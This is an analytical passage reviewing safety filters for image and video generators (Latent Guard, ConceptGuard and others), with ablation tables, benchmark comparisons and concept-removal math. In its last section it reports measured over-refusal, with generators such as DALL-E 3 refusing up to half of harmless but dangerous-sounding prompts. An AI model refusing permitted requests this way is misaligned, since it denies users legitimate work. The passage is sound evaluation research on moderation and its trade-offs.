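### The labels, the safe prompts and the list

Liu and colleagues removed parts of Latent Guard to see how much each contributed. The table gives the AUC for the training concepts.

| Version | Explicit | Synonym | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Without cross-attention | 0.975 | 0.908 | 0.818 |
| Without safe prompts | 0.922 | 0.607 | 0.587 |

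Without safe prompts, the filter could still recognise explicit prompts but not reworded ones, so concept labels alone were not enough. Liu and colleagues removed the safe prompts altogether, so the experiment does not show that each safe prompt has to be rewritten from an unsafe one. Ordinary harmless captions might have restored much of the lost accuracy.

Latent Guard and the classifier both trained on the safe prompts, so those prompts don't explain Latent Guard's lead. The lead might come from its list of 578 concept names, which it compared with each test prompt. When Liu and colleagues gave it only half of these names, its accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.600 on Unsafe Diffusion and from 0.701 to 0.629 on I2P++, below the classifier on both datasets. With a tenth of the names, its accuracy was 0.548 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.561 on I2P++.

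The threshold also makes this result harder to interpret. Removing concepts can increase the smallest distance but never reduce it, so a shorter list can only change verdicts from unsafe to safe. A threshold chosen for the full list may therefore let too many unsafe prompts through when only half the concepts are used. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted the threshold. They also appear to have kept a random selection of concepts, whereas a developer with a shorter list would presumably keep the most useful ones.

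BERTScore's results are further evidence that the list matters. BERTScore was not trained on CoPro, but with the full list and a tuned threshold it scored 0.671 on I2P++, above the classifier's 0.654. A filter with a list can therefore sometimes beat a trained classifier without learning anything from concept labels, though BERTScore scored below the classifier on Unsafe Diffusion.

The results on CoPro suggest that Latent Guard also learned something more general than how to match listed concepts. When its list was cut to a random tenth, its accuracy on explicit prompts for the training concepts fell only from 0.868 to 0.810. Half of the prompts are safe, so accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe prompts blocked and the share of safe prompts allowed. To reach 0.810, the filter must have blocked at least 62% of the unsafe prompts, even if it allowed every safe one. Most of the unsafe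 prompts expressed concepts no longer on the list.

Some of these prompts may have matched a near-synonym that remained on the list. Latent Guard may also have learned a general difference between CoPro's safe and unsafe prompts, since its training pushed every safe prompt away from every concept. This would help it catch harms a developer forgot to list, but it would also make the list a less reliable control, because removing a concept might not make the filter allow prompts about it.

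Liu and colleagues could test the labels separately from the list by removing the list from the trained filter and adding a single safe/unsafe output. If this version still beat the classifier by about five points, the concept labels or the contrastive training must have improved what the filter learned. If the lead disappeared, the list was probably responsible. Without this test, we don't know how much of the gain, if any, comes from the labels.

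Concept labels can also help explain a verdict to a moderator, whether or not they improve detection. In Liu and colleagues' test, the closest concept was the correct one for 93.1% of unsafe prompts. The task may have been easier than real use, because their notation suggests they computed each prompt's embedding with the correct concept as the query, and a deployed filter would not know that concept in advance.

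### Comparisons since 2024

Ma and colleagues retrained Latent Guard on ConceptRisk's text prompts, combined it with CLIPScore for the images, and compared the combination with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model that interprets text and images. The combination was slightly more accurate on ConceptRisk (0.919 against 0.911) but less accurate on a version of T2VSafetyBench with added images (0.837 against 0.882).

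The reversal was clearer for pairs with unsafe text and a safe picture, where the text filter matters most. The Latent Guard combination led 0.997 to 0.949 on ConceptRisk's explicit prompts but trailed 0.860 to 0.937 on T2VSafetyBench. Training on ConceptRisk apparently helped Latent Guard mainly with prompts from the same source, whereas the general model did about equally well on both datasets.

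*Not Safe for All* compares Latent Guard with two filters that do not rely on a list of concepts, using harmful prompts from *T2I-RiskyPrompt* and harmless ones adapted from COCO captions. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to a hypothetical service that receives 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Caught out of 100 | Wrongly blocked out of 9,900 |
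|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 37.3% | 3.8% | 37 | 375 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 30.0% | 0.2% | 30 | 21 |
| NSFW-T | 71.6% | 15.6% | 72 | 1,542 |

NSFW-T, a safe/unsafe classifier, caught almost twice as many harmful prompts as Latent Guard but blocked about four times as many harmless ones. The Moderation API caught somewhat fewer harmful prompts and blocked very few harmless ones. NSFW-T might suit a service for children, while the Moderation API might suit a tool for professional illustrators.

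*Not Safe for All* also used a language model to rewrite the prompts in several English dialects. If a filter responded only to concepts, its results should hardly change. But rewriting the prompts in African American Vernacular English raised the share that Latent Guard blocked from 3.8% to 8.1% for harmless prompts and from 37.3% to 52.4% for harmful ones. NSFW-T was more sensitive to the wording of harmless prompts, blocking 32.4% of them in that dialect and 43.8% in Chicano English, where Latent Guard blocked 2.8%. Detecting concepts may have made Latent Guard less dependent on wording, but the two filters also learned from different data.

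*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) tests its own detector, HyPE, alongside Latent Guard and a safe/unsafe classifier. HyPE learns a boundary around harmless prompts and flags whatever falls outside it. The first three rows of the table give F1 scores, and the others give accuracy on datasets that contain only harmful or only harmless prompts.

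| Test set | Latent Guard | Safe/unsafe classifier | HyPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU (F1) | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| MMA (F1) | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| SneakyPrompt (F1) | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| I2P, harmful only | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| NSFW56k, harmful only | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| COCO, harmless only | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

Latent Guard beat the classifier on MMA and allowed more harmless captions, but it missed many more harmful prompts on I2P and NSFW56k. HyPE did at least as well as both on every test, although it learned its boundary without concept labels or unsafe examples. However, other researchers had already trained its text encoder on pairs of safe and unsafe content, so unsafe examples still contributed to its results. HyPE also learned its boundary from ViSU's harmless prompts, which makes ViSU a favourable test for it.

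A plain safe/unsafe classifier can also do very well with different training data. The one in *SafeGuider* is a small network that reads an embedding of the whole prompt from Stable Diffusion's text encoder. It was trained on about 80% of a dataset of 9,275 harmless captions and 10,585 harmful prompts. It missed 5.5% of the sexual prompts in I2P and 1.4% of the others, and flagged only 0.15% of COCO captions. Latent Guard's accuracy was only 0.701 when Liu and colleagues tested it on a combination of I2P prompts and COCO captions, though they did not use exactly the same samples.

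*SafeGuider* shows that a filter can score highly on this kind of test without concept labels. But the test may be easier than it looks. I2P's prompts come from people using image generators, who often add phrases such as "digital illustration", whereas COCO's captions are plain descriptions of photographs. *SafeGuider*'s training data has a similar contrast, so its classifier may have learned to separate the two styles as well as harmful and harmless content. A fairer test would include harmless prompts written by users of image generators.

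### Whether one kind of harm teaches a filter about another

Liu and colleagues claim that a classifier needs data for every kind of harm, but this is true only if training on one harm does little to help it detect others. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) examines a related assumption, that a text encoder represents all unsafe content similarly. Some safety methods rely on this assumption when they remove a fixed set of "unsafe" directions from a prompt's embedding.

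Park and colleagues collected 30 unsafe terms for each of seven categories, including hate, self-harm and violence. They found the main directions shared by the terms in six categories, then measured how well those directions covered the seventh. The directions covered the seventh category much less well than the other six, and adding more directions did not close the gap. The unsafe categories had about as little in common with one another as unrelated harmless categories did.

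This supports Liu and colleagues' claim only indirectly, because a trained classifier can learn a separate region for each harm and doesn't need all harms to share the same directions. Latent Guard allows a more direct comparison. With a tenth of each concept list, it scored 0.810 on explicit prompts for the training concepts but only 0.620 for the new ones. What it learned about harm in general seems to have transferred poorly to new concepts. Part of the difference may be due to list length, since a tenth is about 58 of the training concepts but only 14 or 15 of the new ones.

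Park and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary harmless ones. It caught 94.5% of the unsafe terms kept out of training and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms. But it flagged 27.0% of harmless terms from subjects close to unsafe content, such as medical emergencies and combat sports. A classifier can therefore perform well on random harmless examples and still do poorly at separating unsafe terms from harmless ones on similar subjects.

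Matched pairs of unsafe and harmless terms may help with this problem. Park and colleagues preserved harmless meanings better when they edited embeddings using the difference between the two terms in each pair than when they used the unsafe terms alone. They did better still when they selected the edits by category. These experiments edited embeddings instead of classifying prompts, but they suggest that a dataset benefits from closely matched safe examples as well as more detailed labels.

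### Blocking something new without retraining

Like an editable concept list, a policy-conditioned filter can avoid retraining, because it can apply a new written rule. *DynaGuard* (2025) presents one such filter for text and tests it on rules that were not in its training data. Other filters have fixed categories, and *LPG* (2026) puts Llama Guard 3 in this group.

These filters can also identify which rules a text breaks. In *AdaGuard* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter filter read policies containing 51 to 100 rules. It gave the correct verdict in 88.4% of cases and identified the exact set of broken rules in 77.2%. A moderator could therefore learn why the filter blocked something even if no one had built a concept list.

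Language-model filters are less reliable when a new rule bans something they would normally allow than when it allows something they would normally ban. *SingGuard* (2026) tests both cases. When content was safe under the default policy but unsafe under the new one, a general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave the correct verdict 38% of the time, and the best version of SingGuard did so 57% of the time. When the new policy allowed content that the default policy banned, they scored 74% and 72%. This is a problem for developers facing a new threat, who mainly need to add bans.

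Training on changing policies helps, but less so when the policies are unfamiliar. The image filter that Song and colleagues built was correct in 86.3% of cases under the kinds of policy it had seen in training and in 69.9% under new ones. Latent Guard scored almost the same on new concepts as on old ones, but it had an easier task, so this does not show that it adapts better. Its new rules were single words or short phrases, and the explicit test prompts usually contained them. A direct comparison would test Latent Guard and a policy-reading filter on the same prompts and the same new concepts, written as rules for the policy-reading filter.

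Latent Guard probably takes less compute to run. It takes about a millisecond to check a prompt against 578 concepts, while Song and colleagues' filter takes 164 milliseconds to check an image, though the hardware and tasks differ. But developers have to retrain Latent Guard whenever they change the text encoder. When Liu and colleagues trained it for the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1, its accuracy on adversarial prompts for the training concepts fell from 0.829 to 0.702.

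## Risk that the text prompt does not show

Latent Guard reads only text, so it cannot check a picture that a user supplies to a video generator. Suppose a user uploads a picture of a man aiming a pistol at a prisoner and writes "he squeezes his right hand". The same prompt is harmless with a picture of a cook holding a lemon over a fish. A prompt-level label must be either safe or unsafe, so it is wrong for one of the two videos. More training data would not help, because a text filter's input is the same in both cases.

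Ma and colleagues designed ConceptGuard for such cases. It considers the picture and text together and compares them with the 200 concepts in ConceptRisk. If any concept matches closely enough, ConceptGuard edits the picture and removes the best-matching concepts from the embeddings of the prompt's words, so that the user gets a harmless video instead of a refusal. Concept labels are useful here in a way that a safe/unsafe verdict is not, because a system has to know what is unsafe before it can remove it.

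### How ConceptGuard combines the picture and the text

CLIP turns the picture and the text into separate embeddings. The simplest way to combine them is to add them, but a harmless text can then mask an unsafe picture. Ma and colleagues tested this with CLIPScore, which flags an input if its embedding is close to a listed concept. When only the picture was unsafe, CLIPScore's accuracy was 77.9% using the picture's embedding alone and 57.6% using the sum.

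ConceptGuard learns how to combine them instead. It shortens the picture and text embeddings from 768 numbers to 256 each, then uses cross-attention to update each one with information from the other. Latent Guard uses cross-attention to pick out the words that matter for a concept, but ConceptGuard's published equations have only one embedding on each side, so there is nothing to pick out: the softmax of a single score is always 1. If the code follows the equations, this step mixes a transformed copy of each embedding into the other.

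Next, a small gating network decides how much the picture and the text should count. Call their updated embeddings *v* and *t*. The gate *G* gives them weights *a* and *b* that add up to 1, and a linear layer *W* fuses the weighted embeddings:

(*a*, *b*) = *G*([*v*; *t*]), *h* = *W*[*a* *v*; *b* *t*]

The semicolon means that one list of numbers follows the other. For the man with the pistol, a well-trained gate might give the picture a weight of 0.8 and the text 0.2, so the harmless text would hide less of the danger.

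ConceptGuard then scores the fused embedding *h* against each concept by taking the cosine similarity between a vector computed from *h* and one computed from the concept's CLIP embedding. It uses the highest score to classify the pair as safe or unsafe, and the ranking shows which concepts the pair seems to express.

The training is contrastive. Let *s*(*i*, *c*) be the score of pair *i* for concept *c*. For an unsafe pair *i* with the concept *c*ᵢ and the safe counterpart *i*′, the penalty is

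−log [ exp(*s*(*i*, *c*ᵢ)/τ) / ( Σⱼ exp(*s*(*i*, *c*ⱼ)/τ) + exp(*s*(*i*′, *c*ᵢ)/τ) ) ]

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over the concepts of all 16 pairs in the batch. The penalty is small if the pair matches its own concept much better than the other concepts in the batch, and much better than its safe counterpart does. A second penalty does the same in the other direction, from concepts to pairs.

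Because this training also pushes near-synonyms apart, it can distort the ranking, which ConceptGuard later uses to decide what to remove.

### How well it detects unsafe pairs

The table gives the share of pairs in ConceptRisk's test data that each filter classified correctly. LLaVA-OneVision is a general model, like Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Each column with unsafe text averages the results for the original prompts and their synonym and adversarial variants.

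| Filter | Both unsafe | Only text unsafe | Only picture unsafe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptGuard | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.944 | 0.976 |
| Latent Guard plus CLIPScore | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.773 | 0.919 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.949 | 0.948 | 0.837 | 0.911 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.637 | 0.849 |
| CLIPScore, picture only | 0.779 | 0.500 | 0.779 | 0.686 |
| CLIPScore, text only | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.500 | 0.624 |

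The scores of exactly 0.500 come from filters that do not receive the unsafe input. If only the picture is unsafe, a text filter receives the same safe text in the unsafe pair and the safe pair, so it classifies both the same way and gets one right. The scores also imply that each test contained as many safe pairs as unsafe ones.

ConceptGuard's lead over the Latent Guard combination comes almost entirely from unsafe pictures with safe text. When the text was unsafe, the two were about equally accurate.

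Because half of the pairs in such a balanced test are safe, a model can score high accuracy while missing many of the unsafe ones. ConceptGuard scored 0.994 when both inputs were unsafe, so if the safe pairs were the same in every column, it wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of them. Its score of 0.944 on unsafe pictures with safe text then means that it missed 10% to 11% of those pictures. By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-VL-72B missed between 22% and 33%, and the Latent Guard combination missed about 45%.

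These results do not show how much the concept labels contributed, because Ma and colleagues did not train a version of ConceptGuard on safe/unsafe labels alone. ConceptGuard was also the only filter in the comparison that trained on ConceptRisk's pictures. Latent Guard trained on the text prompts, and CLIPScore used the pictures only to set a threshold. A filter trained on thousands of unsafe pictures from one image generator should be good at spotting other unsafe pictures from that generator, whatever kind of labels it uses.

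The simpler versions of ConceptGuard support this explanation:

| Version | Only picture unsafe | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.944 | 0.976 |
| Without the gate | 0.939 | 0.966 |
| Without cross-attention | 0.928 | 0.970 |
| Plain average of picture and text | 0.894 | 0.944 |

Even the version that averaged the two inputs scored 0.894 on unsafe pictures with safe text, about 70% of the way from the Latent Guard combination's score to the complete ConceptGuard's. Ma and colleagues describe a "sharp decline" on these pairs without the gate, but the difference is half a percentage point. All four versions used concept labels, so the table can't show what would happen without them. Testing that would require training the same network on the same pairs with a single safe/unsafe output.

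The tests also do not show that a filter has to combine the picture and the text, because every unsafe pair contains at least one input that is unsafe on its own. A developer could run a good text filter and a good image filter separately and block the request if either flagged it. The Latent Guard combination works this way, but its image half is an off-the-shelf similarity score, and a trained image filter might close much of the gap. A filter has to combine the inputs only to catch harm that neither contains alone, as in the pairs that a separate project, *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses to test video generators.

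The general models in the comparison are also dated. *SafeLens* (2026) compares its filter for finished videos with GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Qwen3.5-27B. ConceptGuard's lead of 6.5 percentage points over Qwen2.5-VL-72B is therefore weak evidence that it would beat a current general model.

### A test on prompts from another benchmark

Ma and colleagues tested whether ConceptGuard generalized beyond its own dataset by running it on prompts from *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). This benchmark has 4,400 unsafe prompts for video generators. Of these, 2,325 come from real users, and the rest come from GPT-4 and from methods for attacking image generators.

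The original benchmark has no images, so Ma and colleagues added them to a subset of 695 prompts. For each prompt, Grok-3 described an unsafe first frame, rewrote the text as a safe prompt and described a safe frame to match. Stable Diffusion 3.5 then generated both frames. Each prompt yields three unsafe text-image pairs, for a total of 2,085. The result is called T2VSafetyBench-TI2V, where TI2V stands for text-and-image-to-video.

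| Filter | Both unsafe | Only text unsafe | Only picture unsafe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptGuard | 0.974 | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.960 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.948 | 0.937 | 0.759 | 0.882 |
| Latent Guard plus CLIPScore | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.837 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.889 | 0.929 | 0.675 | 0.831 |

Unlike the Latent Guard combination, ConceptGuard lost little accuracy on the new prompts, even without further training. This is good evidence that ConceptGuard can handle unsafe text from other sources.

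It is weaker evidence about pictures. The training data, ConceptRisk, was also made with Grok-3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the instructions for its safe versions similarly asked for positive or family-friendly scenes. So when only the picture is unsafe, both halves of the pair come from the same tools as the training data. The score of 0.949 on these pairs may not hold for the photographs, screenshots and film stills that people upload.

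ConceptGuard may also recognise more than the concepts on ConceptRisk's list. The benchmark has 27 prompts about public figures and 38 about misinformation, and the list has no concept for either. When both inputs were unsafe, ConceptGuard's accuracy was 0.974 on a balanced test, so it missed at most 36 of the 695 unsafe pairs and flagged at least 29 of these 65. Some of the 65 may also show a listed harm, such as violence. But ConceptGuard may also have learned a general difference between Grok-3's unsafe scenes and its cheerful ones. That would help it catch unlisted harms in this test, but the concepts it named for them would be wrong.

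Another 162 of the prompts belong to a category that Miao and colleagues call temporal risk, in which every frame is harmless but the sequence is not. One example is a billboard that shows the first half of a swear word and then the second. But the instruction to Grok-3 required an openly unsafe first frame for every prompt. For the billboard, that frame would have to show something that is not in the original video. The pairs with unsafe pictures therefore cannot test temporal risk as Miao and colleagues define it, though the pairs with a safe picture and the original text still might.

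### Removing a concept from the prompt

When a pair's highest score passes a threshold, ConceptGuard removes the top-scoring concepts (15 in the experiments) from the prompt's embeddings. It treats the concepts as directions and deletes the part of a word's embedding that lies along them. This adapts a method for text prompts from *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024).

Let *E* be a matrix with one column for each concept, so that 15 concepts with embeddings of length *d* give *d* rows and 15 columns. The matrix

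*P* = *E*(*E*ᵀ*E*)⁻¹*E*ᵀ

projects any embedding onto the space that the concepts span. For a token with embedding *t*, the part that remains after removing the concepts is

*t*′ = *t* − *Pt*

and it is at right angles to every concept in *E*. Ma and colleagues describe *E* as having a row for each concept, but the formula then fails, because *E*ᵀ*E* has no inverse when there are fewer concepts than dimensions. Yoon and colleagues use columns.

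In two dimensions, let "murder" be the only concept, with the embedding (4, 3), and let the prompt have two tokens, "murdered" at (3, 4) and "man" at (0, 5). *E*ᵀ*E* is then 4² + 3² = 25. For "murdered", *E*ᵀ*t* is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, so

*Pt* = (24/25) × (4, 3) = (3.84, 2.88)

*t*′ = (3, 4) − (3.84, 2.88) = (−0.84, 1.12)

The result is at right angles to "murder", because 4 × (−0.84) + 3 × 1.12 = 0. Its length is 1.4, compared with 5 for the original, so most of the token's embedding has been removed. The same calculation for "man" leaves (−2.4, 3.2), whose length is 4.

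ConceptGuard replaces a token's embedding if the token's remaining length is below 98% of the average for the other tokens. For "murdered", 1.4 is below 0.98 × 4 = 3.92, so ConceptGuard replaces its embedding with (−0.84, 1.12). For "man", 4 is above 0.98 × 1.4 = 1.37, so its embedding stays at (0, 5).

Because this rule compares the tokens with one another, it can single out a token even if none of them is harmful. Suppose three ordinary words have remaining lengths of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3. The average of the last two is 4.2, and 98% of that is 4.12, so ConceptGuard would change the first word. The change may be small, but a harmless instruction paired with an unsafe picture can lose part of its meaning because of the picture.

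Near-synonyms cause a different problem. If the example also included "killing" at (5, 3), the two concepts would span the whole plane. Nothing would remain of either token, so the rule could no longer distinguish "murdered" from "man". Real embeddings have so many dimensions that 15 concepts span only a small part of the space, but two near-synonyms still remove two directions. One is for the meaning they share, and the other is for the slight difference between them, which may have nothing to do with harm.

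ConceptGuard uses the altered embeddings only for the first steps of denoising (the first 13, for example), then returns to the original embeddings to preserve detail. It also passes the top concept to Flux.1 Kontext, an image editor, which removes that concept from the user's picture before the picture goes to the video generator.

### How many harmful videos remained

Ma and colleagues tested the complete system on 100 unsafe prompts from ConceptRisk, 25 from each category. CogVideoX generated the videos, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B classified each one as harmful or not.

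| Safeguard | Harmful videos |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| SAFREE, with 15 fixed concepts | 80% |
| Grey mask over the detected concept in the picture | 71% |
| Picture editing only | 62% |
| Complete ConceptGuard | 10% |

The fall from 90% to 10% is far too large to be due to chance, although with 100 prompts the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be about 5% to 17%. Editing the picture and removing the detected concepts from the text both seem to matter. In one example with picture editing only, the video began with a clothed woman, but the prompt told her to undress and the later frames showed her doing so. SAFREE has the opposite limitation, because it changes the text but not the picture. No version removed the detected concepts from the text without also editing the picture, so the separate effect of removing them is unknown.

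All 100 text prompts were unsafe, so the 10% figure does not apply to harmless instructions paired with unsafe pictures. Removing concepts from the text can do little for those pairs, so the result depends mostly on the image editor. Ma and colleagues show one such pair on which ConceptGuard succeeded, which is not enough to establish a success rate.

The test included no harmless prompts either, so it does not show how often ConceptGuard would alter a harmless video. The harmful rate also does not measure how much of the user's request the video still fulfilled.

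All the verdicts come from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Ma and colleagues gave it judging instructions adapted from Miao and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's safety ratings of videos correlated above 0.8 with those of human reviewers for most kinds of risk. That result supports using a model as a judge, but Qwen may make different mistakes from GPT-4. Qwen would have to be badly wrong to produce an 80-point difference by mistake, but it could easily misjudge a few of the 25 videos in a category, and each video counts for four percentage points.

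### Removing a category or removing a concept

The same experiment comes closest to directly comparing categories with concepts. Ma and colleagues repeated it with 15 concepts chosen at random from a single category and edited the picture using the most relevant of the 15. The table shows the percentage of videos that were still harmful.

| Concepts removed | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts | Hateful prompts | Illegal-content prompts |
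|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96 | 84 | 80 |
| 15 random sexual concepts | 68 | 48 | 56 | 68 |
| 15 random violence concepts | 76 | 80 | 48 | 68 |
| 15 random hate concepts | 68 | 72 | 60 | 56 |
| 15 random illegal-content concepts | 76 | 64 | 52 | 68 |
| 15 concepts that ConceptGuard detected | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |

When the random concepts came from the prompt's own category, 68% of the sexual videos, 80% of the violent ones, 60% of the hateful ones and 68% of those with illegal content were still harmful, an average of 69%. When they came from a different category, the average was 63%. The difference could be chance, and it gives no sign that choosing the right category helped. Removing almost any 15 concepts and editing the picture seems to prevent some harmful videos, but the large improvement came only when the concepts were those ConceptGuard had detected.

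The experiment shows that well-chosen concepts work better than random ones from the right category, but not that category labels are useless for this purpose. Each category has 50 concepts, so a random 15 had a 30% chance of including the prompt's own. The 15 drawn for a prompt about arson could have included "hazing", "stalking" and "death threat" but not "arson". A developer who knew only that a prompt was violent would be more likely to remove all 50 violence concepts, or a few general terms such as "violence" and "injury", than to draw 15 at random.

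Evidence from image generation is much more favourable to categories. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used Safe Latent Diffusion to steer Stable Diffusion 1.5 away from the keywords for one or more of seven categories. The table gives the percentage of images that were still harmful, according to two automatic detectors.

| Categories steered away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
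|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| All seven | 48.8 | 13.6 |

The right category prevented nearly all of the harmful images, even without the specific concept. This result probably differs from ConceptGuard's result with random concepts partly because the keywords here described the whole category. The tasks also differ, since these prompts came without a picture and the output was a still image. Sex and violence are also easy to recognise, whereas "illegal activity" might give a generator much less guidance on how to avoid showing bribery.

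Steering away from the wrong category sometimes produced more harmful images than not steering at all. For example, steering away from hate raised the share of harmful images from sexual prompts to 72.4%. Steering away from all seven categories at once also worked much less well than using only the right one. Xiang and colleagues explain that the method combines the categories into a single direction, and they partly cancel each other out.

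ConceptGuard should be less vulnerable to this kind of cancellation. It removes the whole space that its concepts span, so adding a concept does not weaken the removal of the others, though it may also remove more of the prompt's harmless meaning. However, SAFREE removes concepts in a similar way, and it also improved when Xiang and colleagues restricted it to the best-matching category. On prompts from Unsafe Diffusion, the share of harmful images fell from 24.2% to 17.5%, possibly because a larger set of concepts changes which words the method selects.

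The right category can be hard to detect in advance. Xiang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify each prompt, then gave Safe Latent Diffusion only the keywords for that category. Using these keywords instead of all of them at once reduced the share of harmful images from 25.2% to 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench, but increased it from 15.7% to 20.1% on Unsafe Diffusion. Xiang and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to ambiguous prompts that GPT-4o put in the wrong category. Their own method chooses the category again at every denoising step, by comparing each category's direction with the direction in which the prompt is moving the image. With this method, 9.8% of images were harmful on both datasets.

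ConceptGuard chooses its concepts only once, before generation, but the 15 concepts can come from several categories, so a single mistake doesn't necessarily ruin the result. Ma and colleagues could test whether it needs concepts at all by running the same 100 prompts with the category's general keywords in place of the detected concepts, and using the category's name to guide the image editor. If many more videos remained harmful, ConceptGuard's advantage would come from the finer labels. If the results were similar, a dataset that recorded only categories would be enough for this kind of repair, at least for harms as broad and visible as sex and violence.

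## When a listed concept is present but the content is harmless

Latent Guard blocks inputs that come close enough to a listed concept, and ConceptGuard alters them. Both treat the match as a sign of harm, so they can block or alter a harmless request, such as one for a cook with a knife. How much this matters depends on how often such matches are harmless and how often services refuse harmless requests.

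### Mentioning, showing and promoting a concept

A prompt mentions a concept when its words refer to it. The resulting picture shows the concept if a viewer can see it there, and promotes it if the picture presents it as good or encourages people to do it. One does not guarantee the others:

| Prompt | Listed concept | Does the picture show it? | Does the picture promote it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cook slices onions with a knife | Knife | Yes | No |
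| A manager commits fraud at his desk | Fraud | No, only an office | No |
| An anti-war painting of soldiers shooting prisoners | Execution | Yes | No |
| A poster of smiling volunteers for a terrorist group | Terrorism | Only the group's flag | Yes |

A filter that recognised all four concepts would block all four prompts, although many services would want to block only the last. Labelling the picture instead of the prompt corrects the fraud case, because an annotator sees only an office. The knife and painting cases still need a rule about context, because the concept is visible in those pictures even though they are acceptable.

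### How often concept prompts produce unsafe images

Liu and colleagues found that detectors flagged about 23% of the images from CoPro's prompts, half the rate for Unsafe Diffusion, and 37% of those from I2P's. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* reports similar figures for CoPro and I2P, although it used a newer generator (SDXL), a different judge and ten images per prompt. Its own dataset, Wukong-Demons, has a much higher rate.

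| Dataset | Unsafe images | Prompts with at least one unsafe image in ten |
|---|---|---|
| CoPro | 21.4% | 56.1% |
| I2P | 32.3% | 82.8% |
| Wukong-Demons | 54.3% | 90.3% |

The risk in CoPro is concentrated in some of the prompts. If every prompt had the same 21.4% chance of producing an unsafe image, about 91% would have produced at least one in ten attempts, but only 56.1% did. Those prompts produced an average of 3.8 unsafe images out of ten, and the other 43.9% produced none. The paper does not state whether its CoPro sample included the safe counterparts. If it did, the unsafe prompts are riskier than these figures suggest.

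The choice of concepts probably explains part of the higher rate for Wukong-Demons. Its concepts came from a language model that was asked for terms that directly depict unsafe content, which should favour terms like "stabbing" over terms like "fraud". Its prompts could also be up to 70 words long, compared with 20 in CoPro, so they could describe the scene in more detail.

A safe image does not prove that the prompt was harmless. The concept may not be visible in an image, the generator may have failed to draw what the user wanted, or the detector may have missed it. Results from a newer generator suggest that the last two matter. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 1,785 prompts written to be harmful. For 80.5% of them, it returned an image that at least two of three vision-language models judged harmful. These judges also saw the prompt, which may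 have made them stricter, and the prompts were not CoPro's. Even so, 23% probably underestimates how often a current generator would produce something harmful from an openly harmful prompt.

In ViSUv2, the caption and image were both unsafe in only 52.3% of the generated pairs. The full breakdown in the opening section implies that 63% of unsafe captions led to an unsafe image, as did 49% of safe captions, so the verdict on a caption was a weak guide to its image. The 49% would be lower for ordinary safe captions, because a language model had written the ViSUv2 captions around an unsafe concept, and Poppi and colleagues used generators adapted to produce explicit material.

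To check the automatic labels behind these figures, Poppi and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs evenly from the four combinations of safe and unsafe captions and images, and had three people judge each pair. The majority agreed with the automatic label for 86% of the captions and 81% of the images. By the majority's judgement, at least one of the two labels was therefore wrong in between 19% and 33% of the pairs.

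The case for separate labels is stronger for images than for captions. If the automatic labels were perfect, calling every image unsafe would mislabel 39.3% of them, about twice the 19% error rate that people found in the automatic labels. For captions, the two figures are close, at 17.2% and 14%. The comparison is rough because the sample people checked had a different mix of pairs from the full dataset.

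### Harmless prompts that generators refuse

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often image generators refuse harmless prompts that look dangerous. They had a language model write prompts in nine categories, removed the harmful ones, and kept those that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. One is a request for "a tutorial on setting off fireworks to destroy infrastructure in Minecraft". FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL-E 3 refused it, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it.

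The table compares refusals of harmless prompts with safe responses to harmful ones. A response counts as safe if the system refuses or returns an image that the judges consider harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through the developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
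| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Cheng and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off, with a rank correlation of 0.898 between refusing harmless prompts and responding safely to harmful ones. The trade-off is not fixed, though, because DALL-E 3 through the developer interface did better than both FLUX1.1-Pro and Imagen 3 on both measures. Cheng and colleagues credit its text filter, which uses a language model and can consider more of the context. Refusal rates would be much lower for ordinary requests, because the study selected prompts likely to cause refusals.

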